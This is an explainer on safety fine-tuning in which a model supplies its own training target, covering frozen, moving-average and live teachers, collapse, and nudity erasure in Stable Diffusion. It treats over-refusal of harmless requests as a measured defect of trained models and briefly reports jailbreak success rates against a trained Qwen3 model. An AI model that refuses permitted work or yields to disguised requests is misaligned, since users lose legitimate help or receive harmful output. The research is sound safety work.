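# Stability of safety fine-tuning when the model supplies its own training target

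## How a model can supply its own training target

Safety fine-tuning is further training that makes an AI model less likely to produce unwanted output, such as instructions for a crime, a sexual image or somebody's private details. This training needs a target, which specifies what the model should have produced. An optimiser adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to bring its output closer to the target. Usually the target comes from outside the model. People or a larger model write good answers, and the model being trained learns to imitate them.

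The training target can also come from the model itself. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, taken at a different point in training or given different input. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) puts the literature on a single variant of self-distillation at more than two hundred works. The method saves compute because no larger model has to run alongside the student, and it keeps the target close to the way the model already writes. The risk is that the model's errors enter its own target. Target and student may then drift, moving gradually away from the starting model together in ways nobody intended. Training may also end in collapse, where the model loses variety or function and produces, for example, uniformly short refusals, repeated text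 or blank images.

### One harmful request, two copies

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 150,000 in Qwen3, a family of open models common in this research), then draws one token from this list of probabilities, called the next-token distribution. Suppose a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's car and, for simplicity, the answer can start with only three tokens. "Sure" has probability 0.80, while "Sorry" and "I" (the start of "I can't help with that") have 0.10 each. In this example, the model draws "Sure" and continues the answer from there.

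A second copy of the same model now receives the same request with a safety instruction in front of it. It reads the first copy's answer rather than writing its own, and at every position it computes its own distribution for the next token given the words so far. With the instruction, the probabilities at the first position become 0.02 for "Sure" and 0.49 for each of the two refusals. Training then moves the first copy's distribution, computed without any safety instruction, towards the second copy's. The first copy is the student and the second is the teacher. The safety instruction is privileged context, meaning text that only the teacher receives.

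Robert and Qader explain what one such adjustment does. The model gives each token a raw score, which it converts into a probability. With the loss that most of these methods start from, the optimiser pushes each raw score in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. Here "Sure" gets a push of −0.78 and the two refusals get +0.39 each. Every later position gets the same kind of correction, so an answer of several hundred tokens produces several hundred corrections. If training works, the model learns to refuse without the instruction. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) train language models this way in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, adding a context that encourages helpfulness for harmless requests.

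### From outside references to live teachers

The source most independent of the student is an outside reference, which can be a different model, human-written data, or a reward model (a model that scores answers). Mistakes the student picks up during training cannot affect this reference, but an outside teacher also introduces habits the student never had. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) examined three such methods on LLaVA-CoT, a model that reasons about images and text. These methods made attacks succeed much less often but increased over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

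A frozen teacher is a copy of the starting model whose weights never change during training. It cannot drift, but it also cannot improve, so throughout training it makes the same mistakes under the safety instruction as the starting model.

With periodic refresh, the trainer copies the student into the teacher at intervals and keeps the teacher frozen in between. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) applies this to safety training, using a fixed copy of the model as the teacher within each iteration.

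An EMA teacher's weights are an exponential moving average of the student's, so they change a little at every step, lag behind the student's, and smooth out sudden changes. A live teacher avoids this lag by using the student's current weights. *StepSafe* (2026), which trains a model to intervene at the right moment, uses a live teacher that differs from the student only in that its input also includes the annotated verdict and the relevant evidence. Without that extra text, the teacher and student would give identical distributions, and there would be nothing to learn.

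All four self-supplied teachers are the same model at the first training step. They diverge only as the student's weights change, so there may be little difference between them in a short run.

### The moving average and its half-life

Write θ for the student's weights and φ for the teacher's. After each training step the EMA teacher changes by the rule

φ ← (1 − α)φ + αθ

where α is the update rate. At α = 0.01 the teacher moves one hundredth of the way towards the student. Setting α to 0 gives a frozen teacher, and setting it to 1 gives a live one.

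An update rate α is easier to interpret as a half-life. If the student stopped changing, the gap between teacher and student would be multiplied by 1 − α at each step, so it would halve after ln 0.5 / ln(1 − α) steps, or roughly 0.69/α for small rates. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the mean age of the student snapshots blended into the teacher, which is (1 − α)/α. This is longer than the half-life because very old snapshots keep a small share.

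| Update rate | Decay (1 − update rate) | Half-life in steps | Mean age in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | about 2 | about 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | about 14 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | about 69 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | about 693 | 999 |

Mean age can be used to compare an EMA teacher with one that is refreshed periodically. A teacher that copies the student every 50 steps is on average 24.5 steps behind it. Guo and colleagues match this with an EMA update rate of 0.04, which gives a mean age of 24 steps.

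Some authors report an EMA teacher's update rate and others report its decay, which is one minus the update rate, and the symbol doesn't reliably show which is meant. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, try update rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, try decays of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. These decays give half-lives of about 0.6, 1 and 2 steps, so even the slowest of these teachers closely tracks the current student. The slowest teacher that Shenfeld and colleagues try has a half-life about 35 times as long. Both groups use the term "EMA teacher", but a finding about one group's teachers is weak evidence about the other's.

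The length of the run matters just as much. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) reports that removing a concept from an image model typically takes only 100 to 200 iterations. After 200 steps at an update rate of 0.001, the starting weights still make up 82% of the average, so the teacher barely changes. At a rate of 0.05, they make up almost none of it.

### Weights, context and samples

The teachers discussed so far differ in their weights. The choice of weights is easy to confuse with the choice of what input the teacher receives or whose samples the training uses. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) insist on separating the teacher's schedule from its privileged information, and this distinction matters a great deal for stability.

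Feedback through the weights happens only if the teacher's weights change during training. The student picks up an error, the teacher absorbs it, and the error returns as part of the target. Distortion through context can happen even with a frozen teacher. If the teacher's safety instruction is badly worded, it may produce curt refusals throughout training, and the student will learn them. Shenfeld and colleagues saw a mild case of this. Their teacher received a text or a worked example, and the student, which received neither, still sometimes began its answers with "Based on the text..." Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss suppressed these openings, though they call this a heuristic fix.

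Privileged context can also be a plainer version of the prompt rather than extra text. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, the student receives a request disguised by an attacker, while the teacher receives the original, which it refuses by default. Adding a system instruction is optional.

Training is on-policy when the student learns from outputs it has just produced, and off-policy when the outputs come from elsewhere, including from an earlier version of the student. Self-written answers can therefore be off-policy. In ThinkSafe, a method by Lee and colleagues (2026) that Fu and colleagues reproduce for comparison, the starting model writes refusals under a refusal instruction, a safety classifier filters them, and the model is then trained to imitate that fixed set. Song and Zheng add that having the teacher score an old answer again refreshes the corrections, but the answer itself stays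 stale.

The argument for on-policy training is that a model must continue from what it has already written. If it has written "Sure, here is how", a stored refusal doesn't show it what to write next, but a teacher that scores that answer gives a distribution for the next word. That distribution may be poor, because the teacher has to continue from the same opening, and *EOPSA* (2026) reports that the teacher's guidance breaks down late in answers that began badly. On-policy training also took Shenfeld and colleagues about 2.5 times the computation and roughly four times the hours of ordinary fine-tuning on fixed answers.

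The same choices apply to image models. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) removes a concept by having the student generate from a prompt that names it, while a frozen copy of the model, the reference, receives the same prompt with a safe subject substituted. The student learns to match the reference at the points along the student's own generation path. To preserve everything else, training also includes anchor prompts, which never request the concept and are given unchanged to both copies.

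| Method | Teacher's weights | Teacher's input | Source of the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Frozen | Request plus a safety or helpfulness context | Current student |
| *OPSD-Erase* | Frozen | Prompt with a safe subject | Current student |
| *Adversarial Self-Distillation* | Refreshed each iteration | Request without the attack | Current student |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | EMA | Request plus a worked example | Current student |
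| *StepSafe* | Live | Annotated verdict and evidence | Current student |
| ThinkSafe | Starting model | Request plus a refusal instruction | Starting model, in advance |

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Moving one distribution towards another requires a measure of distance, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, but its value depends on the order in which they are compared. Forward KL weights by the teacher's probabilities, summing T × ln(T/S) over all tokens, where T and S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for a token. Reverse KL weights by the student's probabilities, summing S × ln(S/T).

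The teacher in the car example could have two imperfect students. The narrow student has learnt a single refusal, while the broad student has kept both refusals but still outputs "Sure" far too often.

| | "Sorry" | "I" | "Sure" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Narrow student | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Broad student | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

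Forward KL is lower for the broad student, because the narrow one gives almost no probability to an answer to which the teacher gives 49%. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow student, because the broad one puts 40% on a word that the teacher is very unlikely to produce. Neither is obviously safer, since reverse KL penalizes a stock refusal less and forward KL penalizes some compliance less. A student that matched the teacher exactly would score zero on both.

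The effect also appears on practical tasks. Robert and Qader cite a comparison on translation, summarisation and arithmetic in which reverse KL gave the best performance and the least varied output, while forward KL gave the worst performance and the most varied output. Papers still differ in which divergence they use, and some use more than one. *EOPSA* uses reverse KL for its safety objective. Fu and colleagues define theirs with forward KL but train on an equal mixture of the two. Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method from reverse KL but report that forward KL works best in practice. Guo and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each distribution with the average of both.

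### Holding the target still within a step

A live teacher shares its weights with the student, so an optimiser could shrink the divergence either by making the uninstructed model more cautious or by making the instructed model less cautious. A stop-gradient rules out the second, unwanted route by treating the teacher's distribution as a constant while the optimiser computes the weight update. *StepSafe* writes the stop-gradient explicitly into its loss. When the teacher is a separate copy, its output is naturally treated as fixed.

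The protection lasts for one step. After the weights update, the live teacher uses the new weights to compute its next target, so feedback from student to teacher resumes. The next section covers the conditions under which this loop settles.

The answers the student samples also depend on its weights. An early token affects every token after it, and a full calculation of the update would account for this. Most implementations ignore the effect and treat the sampled text as fixed. Shenfeld and colleagues tried three ways of computing the update and got the most stable training from one that ignores the effect, even though it is biased in theory.

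### Noise prediction in image models

Image generators of the diffusion type have no next token. They start from random noise and clean it up over a series of steps, and at each step the network predicts the noise in the current half-finished image. (Newer "flow" models predict a velocity, the direction in which to move the image, and the prediction plays the same part.) Write v(z, c) for the prediction on a half-finished image z with prompt c, and v(z, ∅) for the prediction with an empty prompt. The gap between them,

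δ = v(z, c) − v(z, ∅),

is the model's own estimate of what the prompt contributes. Ordinary generation exaggerates it, a trick known as classifier-free guidance. If one coordinate of the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the gap is 0.3, and a guidance strength of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1.

Erasure subtracts δ, the gap between the prompted and unprompted predictions, instead of adding it. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD; Gandikota et al., 2023) takes both predictions from a frozen copy of the model and sets the target for the prompted prediction at v(z, ∅) − ηδ, where η is a chosen strength. At η = 1, the coordinate in the example gets a target of −0.1. The student learns to respond to "nudity" by steering away from it. Training uses no outside picture of a correct result, so the target is only as good as δ. *Haste Makes Waste?* questions the quality of δ in fast generators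 that need only a few steps. It hypothesizes that the extra training that makes them fast changes the prompted and unprompted predictions differently and leaves irrelevant information in δ.

The loss for images is normally the squared difference between prediction and target, which is closely related to KL divergence. If each denoising step samples from a Gaussian centred on the predicted image, and the teacher's and student's Gaussians have the same variance, the KL divergence between them is the squared distance between their centres divided by a constant. Forward and reverse KL are therefore equal. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes recent work that uses these per-step divergences to train image models on their own samples. Older distillation methods used images that came from the teacher or were computed in advance.

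### Measuring removal, damage and variety

The obvious test is whether the unwanted behaviour has gone. For an image model, that means counting generated pictures in which a detector still finds the erased concept. For a language model, Fu and colleagues gave the trained model harmful requests from three public test sets and used a classifier, Llama Guard, to judge the answers. Attack success rate measures how often requests disguised to get past a refusal succeed, and it depends heavily on how successes are counted. For Qwen3-8B after training, 0.70% of attempts with human-written jailbreak templates succeeded, but at least one template worked for 61.60% of the harmful behaviours.

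Over-refusal needs separate tests because, as *Safe in Its Own Words* points out, standard utility benchmarks do not directly capture it. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, and WildBenign contains harmless prompts from a larger jailbreak collection. Researchers usually check retained ability separately, with sets of questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and code.

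Averaging these results can hide problems. The composite safety score in Fu and colleagues is one minus the mean of five rates, three for harmful answers and two for over-refusal. A model that refused every request would score 60 out of 100, slightly above the untreated Qwen3-0.6B's 59.78. On Qwen3-1.7B, their method scores 92.90 on this composite and ThinkSafe scores 89.85, but their method refuses 20.79% of WildBenign prompts against ThinkSafe's 7.62%, a difference most users would notice before the gap in composite scores.

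Average ability scores can also obscure uneven changes. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on science questions with ordinary off-policy training, its average over six older tests fell from 65.5 to 53.4. Its score for following instructions fell much further, from 74.3 to 35.3, while its score on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, went up.

A model's answers can become less varied even as its score rises. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a problem succeeds, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of sixteen does. Robert and Qader cite an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which self-distillation raised pass@1 from 71.9 to 73.4 but lowered pass@16 from 83.6 to 78.5. The model had become more reliable on average but had lost some of its rarer routes to a solution. Safety prompts have no single correct answer, so *Constitutional On-Policy Safe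 Distillation* (2026) samples sixteen answers, measures how little their wording overlaps (one minus Self-BLEU), and plots this beside safety. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its next-token probabilities, takes less compute to measure but is a poor substitute. In the experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, the self-distilled model had higher entropy than a model trained by reinforcement learning, but less variety in what it could do.

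When the teacher changes during training, drift is better measured from the starting model than from the teacher, because the gap between student and teacher can stay small while both move away from where they started. Guo and colleagues take a small gap in a closely coupled pair as a sign that the teacher is hardly restraining the student. Shenfeld and colleagues measured a divergence from the starting model of 1.26 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.68 for their teacher with a worked example in its prompt. Guo and colleagues also track entropy and answer length throughout the run, because the longest answers can grow before the averages change. They define collapse as the first test at which mean accuracy over sixteen samples falls below 1%, so a model that has only become dull, or that refuses a fifth of harmless requests, does not count as collapsed.

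## Why a self-supplied target settles, drifts or collapses

### The loop reduced to one number

A simplified version of the erasure rule for image models replaces δ, the gap between the prompted and unprompted predictions, with a single number, g. The target is then −η times the teacher's gap. In this example, the starting gap g₀ is 1, η is 3, and each training step moves the student 1% of the way to the current target.

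With a frozen teacher, the target stays at −3, and the student ends there. In general, the student ends at −ηg₀, which is the reversal the designer intended.

A live teacher uses the student's current gap, so the target moves whenever the student does. The target starts at −3 but is only −1.5 once the student's gap has shrunk to 0.5. Each step multiplies the gap by 0.96, which leaves less than 0.02 after 100 steps. The gap and the target both converge to zero, where the prompt has no effect. This still counts as erasure, but it is weaker than steering away from the concept.

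Now suppose the trainer fits the student fully to the target before each refresh of the teacher. Each refresh then multiplies the gap by −η, so with η = 3 a gap of 1 becomes −3, then 9, then −27. The model alternates between avoiding the concept and producing it, and the swings grow each time. If η is below 1 the swings die out, and if it is exactly 1 they stay the same size.

The live teacher and the full refit are the two extremes of how far the student moves toward the target before each refresh. If it covers a fraction s of the distance, every cycle multiplies the gap by 1 − s(1 + η), and the loop diverges once s exceeds 2/(1 + η). For η = 3 that limit is one half, which the student reaches after about 69 steps if each step covers 1% of the remaining distance. The loop therefore settles with a refresh every 50 steps but diverges with one every 100 steps.

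An EMA teacher ends where the live teacher does, but much later. Suppose the student moves 10% of the way to its target per step and the teacher's update rate is 0.001. The student's gap drops to about −2.7 within 40 steps, close to the frozen result. It then rises toward zero, reaching −1.4 at step 200 and −0.05 at step 1,000, because averaging in the student's reversed gap shrinks the teacher's. Negative guidance in Stable Diffusion, which the next section covers, uses short enough runs for this delay to matter.

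| Target | Frozen teacher | Live teacher, small steps | Full refit before each refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 × teacher's gap | Ends at −3 | Shrinks to 0 | 1, −3, 9, −27 |
| −0.5 × teacher's gap | Ends at −0.5 | Shrinks to 0 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 |
| Zero gap | Ends at 0 | Shrinks to 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.5 × teacher's gap | Ends at 1.5 | Grows without limit | 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 |

A target of zero gap treats the prompt as empty. It settles under every schedule because the teacher's gap doesn't affect the calculation. A target that exaggerates the gap settles only if the teacher stays frozen.

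*The Teacher Is Already Inside* (Zhang, 2026) analyses a similar exaggeration in looped language models, which run the same layers several times per token and produce a prediction after each pass. The training target, or teacher, enlarges the difference between the first and last predictions by half. Zhang proves that if the teacher is recomputed each time the model has fully fitted it, the difference grows 1.5-fold per round, or about 58-fold in ten rounds. In the limit, the model puts all its probability on whichever token the last pass favours most relative to the first, however unlikely that token was. The proof assumes idealised rounds, and Zhang trained only with a frozen teacher, which raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 61.15% to 63.69%.

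No refresh schedule is safe for every kind of target. Guo and colleagues attribute the stability of their language models to freezing the target completely between refreshes, but a long freeze gives the student time to overshoot when the target is strongly reversed.

### Drift in what the two predictions share

The example tracks only the gap between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. In a real model, both predictions can shift by the same amount and leave the gap unchanged. Suppose one coordinate of the prediction is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.2 without it. If both rise by 1, the gap is still 0.3. With a live teacher, the loss depends only on the gap, so the shift doesn't change the loss and no gradient pushes the two predictions back down.

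Training can easily cause such a shift, since both predictions come from the same weights. Suppose that whenever training lowers the prompted prediction, the unprompted one falls by half as much. The live-teacher loop stops when the two predictions are equal, which happens at −0.1. If the unprompted prediction instead falls by nine tenths as much, they meet at −2.5. The training loss is zero in both cases, although the second model's unprompted prediction is far from where it started.

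A frozen teacher limits this damage but does not repair it. At η = 1, it gives the prompted prediction a fixed target of −0.1, so the unprompted prediction stops at −0.34 with the same nine-tenths spillover. The trainer needs a separate loss term to pull the unprompted prediction back towards 0.2. This term ties ordinary predictions to the starting model, as the anchor prompts in *OPSD-Erase* do.

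The same arithmetic can produce over-refusal in a language model. Suppose the model answers a harmless question 99% of the time, and a safety instruction lowers the log-odds of answering by 1, which gives 97.3%. A student trained to match a frozen teacher stops at 97.3%. If the trainer instead refreshes the teacher after each full fit, and the instruction subtracts another 1 every time, the next four rounds give 93%, 83%, 64% and 40%. The instruction's effect would probably weaken as the model became more cautious. But even if it shrank by a fifth each round, the total drop in log-odds would approach 5, and the model would again end at about 40%.

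If a model refuses everything, training with a live teacher leaves it that way, because the model gives the same answer with and without the instruction. A frozen teacher does correct it, as long as training includes harmless requests that the starting model would have answered.

There is little direct evidence of this kind of drift. The closest case is a toy example in *Recurrent Self-Improvement* (2026), where the student is the second pass of a looped model, the teacher is the fourth, and both depend on a single weight. At first, the student assigns the correct token a probability of 27% and the teacher assigns it 73%. One stop-gradient step raises the student's probability and lowers the teacher's. Repeating the step with the same formula brings both to 50%, so the loss falls to zero even though the teacher's prediction has become worse.

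The evidence from trained language models concerns the loop as a whole. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that an EMA teacher with an update rate of 0.05 did more harm than a frozen one, and attributes this to confident outputs making the teacher even more confident. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training with a live teacher diverged, which they attribute to the loop amplifying small random fluctuations.

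### The same loop in image recognition

Vision researchers ran into this problem several years earlier, when they tried to train networks with few or no labels. In *Mean teachers are better role models*, Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) trained a student network on photographs of house numbers. The student learned from labels where they existed, and on every image it also learned to match the prediction of an EMA teacher that processed the same image under different noise. Tarvainen and Valpola warned of confirmation bias, in which the self-generated targets outweigh the labels and the model stops learning anything new.

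When only 250 of the 73,257 images were labelled, the error rate was 27.77% from labels alone, 9.69% with a live teacher and 4.35% with the EMA teacher. When every image was labelled, the two teachers tied at 2.50%. The EMA teacher therefore gave better targets when labels were scarce, but even then the labels were there to prevent collapse. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the live-teacher baseline had no stop-gradient.

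Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) removed the labels in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*. In their method, BYOL, the student receives one distorted view of an image and predicts the teacher's internal representation of another view. A network that gave the same output for every image would meet this goal perfectly but be useless. To test for this, they trained a simple classifier on the finished representation to sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, where guessing scores 0.1%.

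| Teacher in BYOL | Update rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 0 | 18.8% |
| EMA | 0.001 | 69.8% |
| EMA | 0.01 | 72.5% |
| EMA | 0.1 | 68.4% |
| Live | 1 | 0.3% |

A random network scores only 1.4% by itself, so the frozen teacher's result shows that a student can clearly outperform a poor fixed target. Students did much better with moving teachers, and update rates across a hundredfold range worked about equally well.

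BYOL's student also has a predictor, a small extra network that the teacher lacks. Without the predictor, accuracy fell to 0.2%, even with a slow teacher. With a predictor that learned faster, accuracy reached 66.5% with a live teacher. Grill and colleagues concluded that the slow teacher may help mainly by giving the predictor time to keep up.

*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduced SimSiam, which uses a live teacher instead of a slow one, along with a predictor and a stop-gradient. It reached 67.7% accuracy. Removing only the stop-gradient reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The loss dropped to its minimum almost at once, and the network's output became constant.

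Removing only the predictor also gave 0.1%, because the stop-gradient then only halves the step size. SimSiam gives each of the two views to the student once and to the teacher once. Without a predictor, the two one-sided gradients add up to exactly half the gradient of the loss without a stop-gradient.

Chen and He think a moving-average teacher may improve accuracy but has no direct role in preventing collapse. BYOL's result with a live teacher and a predictor that learns faster supports this view. Mean Teacher's accuracy gains are consistent with it, because labels already guard against collapse in that setting.

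Later work narrowed the claim for the stop-gradient. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) found that small networks trained on large datasets are likely to collapse even with a stop-gradient. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) found that, in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, the stop-gradient suppressed a collapse that otherwise came late in training, without disrupting early learning.

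Robert and Qader apply these lessons to language models, where the privileged context makes teacher and student different, as the predictor did in vision. They add that no one has tested in language models whether the stop-gradient is enough without a slow teacher. The parallel is loose because a predictor keeps adapting throughout training, whereas the effect of a safety instruction fades as the student absorbs it. Vision networks also start from random weights, while safety fine-tuning starts from a competent model, which is much further from producing constant output.

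### Refitting a model to its own predictions

A loop can also run through a model's predictions, with no teacher weights carried over. Each round trains a fresh model on the previous model's predictions for the training inputs. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) derives mathematically how repeated rounds affect the resulting model.

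The setting is regression, which means fitting a curve to labelled points. Among all curves whose average squared error is within a fixed tolerance, training picks the one with the smallest regularisation penalty, usually the smoothest. Each later round keeps the same inputs but uses the previous curve's exact predictions as labels.

The analysis splits the curve into components, each with a strength d that depends on the inputs and the penalty. Each round multiplies a component by d/(c + d), where c is a positive number determined by the tolerance. If c is 0.1, a component with d = 1 keeps 91% of its size per round and has 62% left after five rounds, while one with d = 0.1 keeps 50% per round and has 3% left after five. In the full theory, c also grows as the predictions shrink, so each round removes a larger share of every component.

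Losing weak components helps at first, because much of what they carry is noise. Further rounds remove real structure. In the end the predictions become so small that a flat line at zero lies within the tolerance, and every later round returns zero. Mobahi and colleagues guarantee a minimum number of rounds before this happens:

(‖y₀‖/√(Kε) − 1)/κ

Here ‖y₀‖ is the size of the original labels, K the number of points, ε the tolerance and κ the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest. If ‖y₀‖ is 101 times √(Kε) and κ is 10, the curve does not collapse for at least ten rounds. In the paper's demonstration, with 11 noisy points from a sine wave, the solution collapsed after four fits. With zero tolerance, nothing changes because each round reproduces its labels exactly.

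Neural networks showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled photographs, with test accuracy rising over the first rounds and then declining. Stopping a single round of training early did not reproduce the effect. The theory only approximates neural networks, and is most accurate for very wide ones. The similar rise and fall is therefore encouraging, but the guaranteed number of rounds doesn't carry over.

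### Model collapse and the value of old data

Generative models add another source of error, because each generation learns from a random sample of the previous one's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the resulting decline model collapse. A model first loses rare events, and later converges on output with little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

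Shumailov and colleagues trace the decline to finite samples, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and imperfect training procedures. Finite samples are enough to cause it. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the next generation learns from 1,000 samples. There is a 37% chance that the outcome never appears. If it doesn't, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. Over enough generations, only one outcome remains. Shumailov and colleagues also prove that the variance of a bell curve shrinks to zero when the curve is repeatedly refitted to samples of itself.

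They also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on text the previous one had produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance declined only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that such experiments mostly replace old data with new. They kept the original data and every later batch instead. In linear regression they could calculate the difference exactly. When each batch replaces the last, the error after n rounds is n times the first-round error. When batches accumulate, it is the first-round error times

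1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds the error has grown 100-fold in one case and 1.63-fold in the other. The noise from round i enters a dataset of which it makes up only one part in i, and squaring turns that into 1/i².

Their experiments mostly agree. Language models of up to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, got worse when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to the earlier data. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, because models still got worse when trained on a purely synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate. Accumulating data only partly protected an image model trained on faces, which slowly got worse and stopped producing details such as glasses.

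More recent theory mostly refines the conditions. *Context Collapse* (2026) finds the same split in linear regression, where the model's parameters follow a random walk if data is replaced and converge if it accumulates. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that loops mixing real and synthetic data are safe only while the synthetic share stays below task-dependent limits. Bounded error can still be appreciable, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

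Training without real data doesn't always lead to decline. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that generations of learners can stabilise on a structured dataset, though its theory leaves out the nonlinear steps that practical networks depend on.

### Which assumptions fail in a narrow edit

These theories describe models that relearn a whole task from their own output. Safety fine-tuning changes one behaviour in a model that already works, so several of the theories' assumptions do not hold.

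Sampling loses less of the teacher's distribution when the student matches the full next-token distribution, because the target then includes a probability for every token. A 1-in-1,000 token stays in the target even if the student never draws it. Sampling still decides which openings receive training. Methods that imitate complete written answers are more exposed to this loss, although one that writes its answers only once, as ThinkSafe does, is exposed for a single generation instead of many.

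The regression theory assumes a fresh fit each round, with a penalty that pulls towards a flat line. Fine-tuning continues from existing weights, and a short run with small steps stays near the starting model, so the prediction that everything shrinks to zero doesn't carry over. The model might still lose fine distinctions, such as the one between a dangerous request and a harmless one with the same vocabulary.

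Continuing from existing weights brings a risk that data-only theories leave out. *SIGMA* (2026) compares loops that restart from the same base model every generation with loops that inherit the previous generation's weights. Drift accumulates only when weights are inherited, as they are in safety fine-tuning. Most of the model's capabilities never appear in the safety data, so resampling does not erode them, but training on that data still changes them, and no target corrects those changes.

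The number of rounds also differs. The collapse proofs concern what happens as the rounds continue without end, while many safety runs last a few hundred steps. Short runs offer some protection against collapse, but they are also weak evidence of stability. Robert and Qader note that documented collapses in on-policy self-distillation came after several hundred steps.

The accumulation result's guarantee depends on original data staying in the student's training set. Robert and Qader point out that in self-distillation for mathematics, the real data is a reference solution that appears only in the teacher's context, so the guarantee does not apply. Safety training has a further problem, because keeping all of the starting model's answers would preserve the harmful ones that the trainer wants to remove. The retained data therefore has to come from harmless requests, and it protects only the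 abilities that those requests exercise.

Nothing comparable protects variety inside the edited region. Robert and Qader describe a "rich-get-richer" effect that Nicolicioiu and colleagues found in mathematics. A worked example sampled from the model's own successes usually shows its most common method, so rarer correct methods get little support and disappear. Training a model on its own refusals could make them less varied in the same way, and a test that only counts refusals would not detect the change.

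## Erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion with a moving-average teacher

Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD) is an early example of safety training in which the model supplies its own target and that target changes during training. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) used it in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* to stop the image generator Stable Diffusion from producing nude images. They credit a moving average of the student's weights with preserving the rest of the model's knowledge.

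Anyone can download Stable Diffusion's weights and switch off the filter that shipped with the first version. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit images from the training data and retrained the model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) found in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that this only partly worked, because on 4,703 test prompts version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts and version 2.0 still produced 417. Editing the finished weights takes far less computation. A typical run takes about an hour on one consumer graphics card, according to Kim and colleagues.

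### ESD and its frozen target

SDD was designed to improve on Gandikota and colleagues' own method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). In each of ESD's 1,000 training steps, the student starts from random noise and partly generates an image from the prompt "nudity". A frozen copy of the starting model then sets the target for that partial image, using the negative-guidance rule given earlier with strength η. ESD therefore combines a frozen teacher with on-policy samples.

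The result depends on which weights the trainer changes. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt's text influences the image, while ESD-u trains all the other layers. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for erasing nudity because Stable Diffusion also produces nude images from prompts that don't mention nudity. With η at 1, ESD-u cut the 796 images to 134.

A frozen target did not prevent damage elsewhere. Gandikota and colleagues raised η and measured how well an image classifier still recognised ordinary objects in the model's pictures:

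| Strength η | Nudity removed | Drop in object recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

### SDD step by step

SDD drops the negative guidance and asks only that the prompt "nudity" have no more effect than an empty prompt. Its loss is

‖v_θ(z, c) − sg(v_θ(z, ∅))‖²

where z is a half-finished image, c is the prompt "nudity", v_θ is the student's noise prediction and sg is the stop-gradient. Both predictions come from the student's current weights.

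Training begins by making a second copy of the model, which will become the moving average. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The EMA copy starts from random noise and denoises it under the prompt "nudity", with a guidance strength of 3, stopping at a random point.
2. The student predicts the noise in this half-finished image twice, once with an empty prompt and once with "nudity".
3. The optimiser moves the student's "nudity" prediction towards its unprompted prediction, which it treats as a constant.
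4. The EMA copy moves one thousandth of the way towards the student.

Only the cross-attention layers change. After 1,500 steps, Kim and colleagues discard the student and release the EMA copy.

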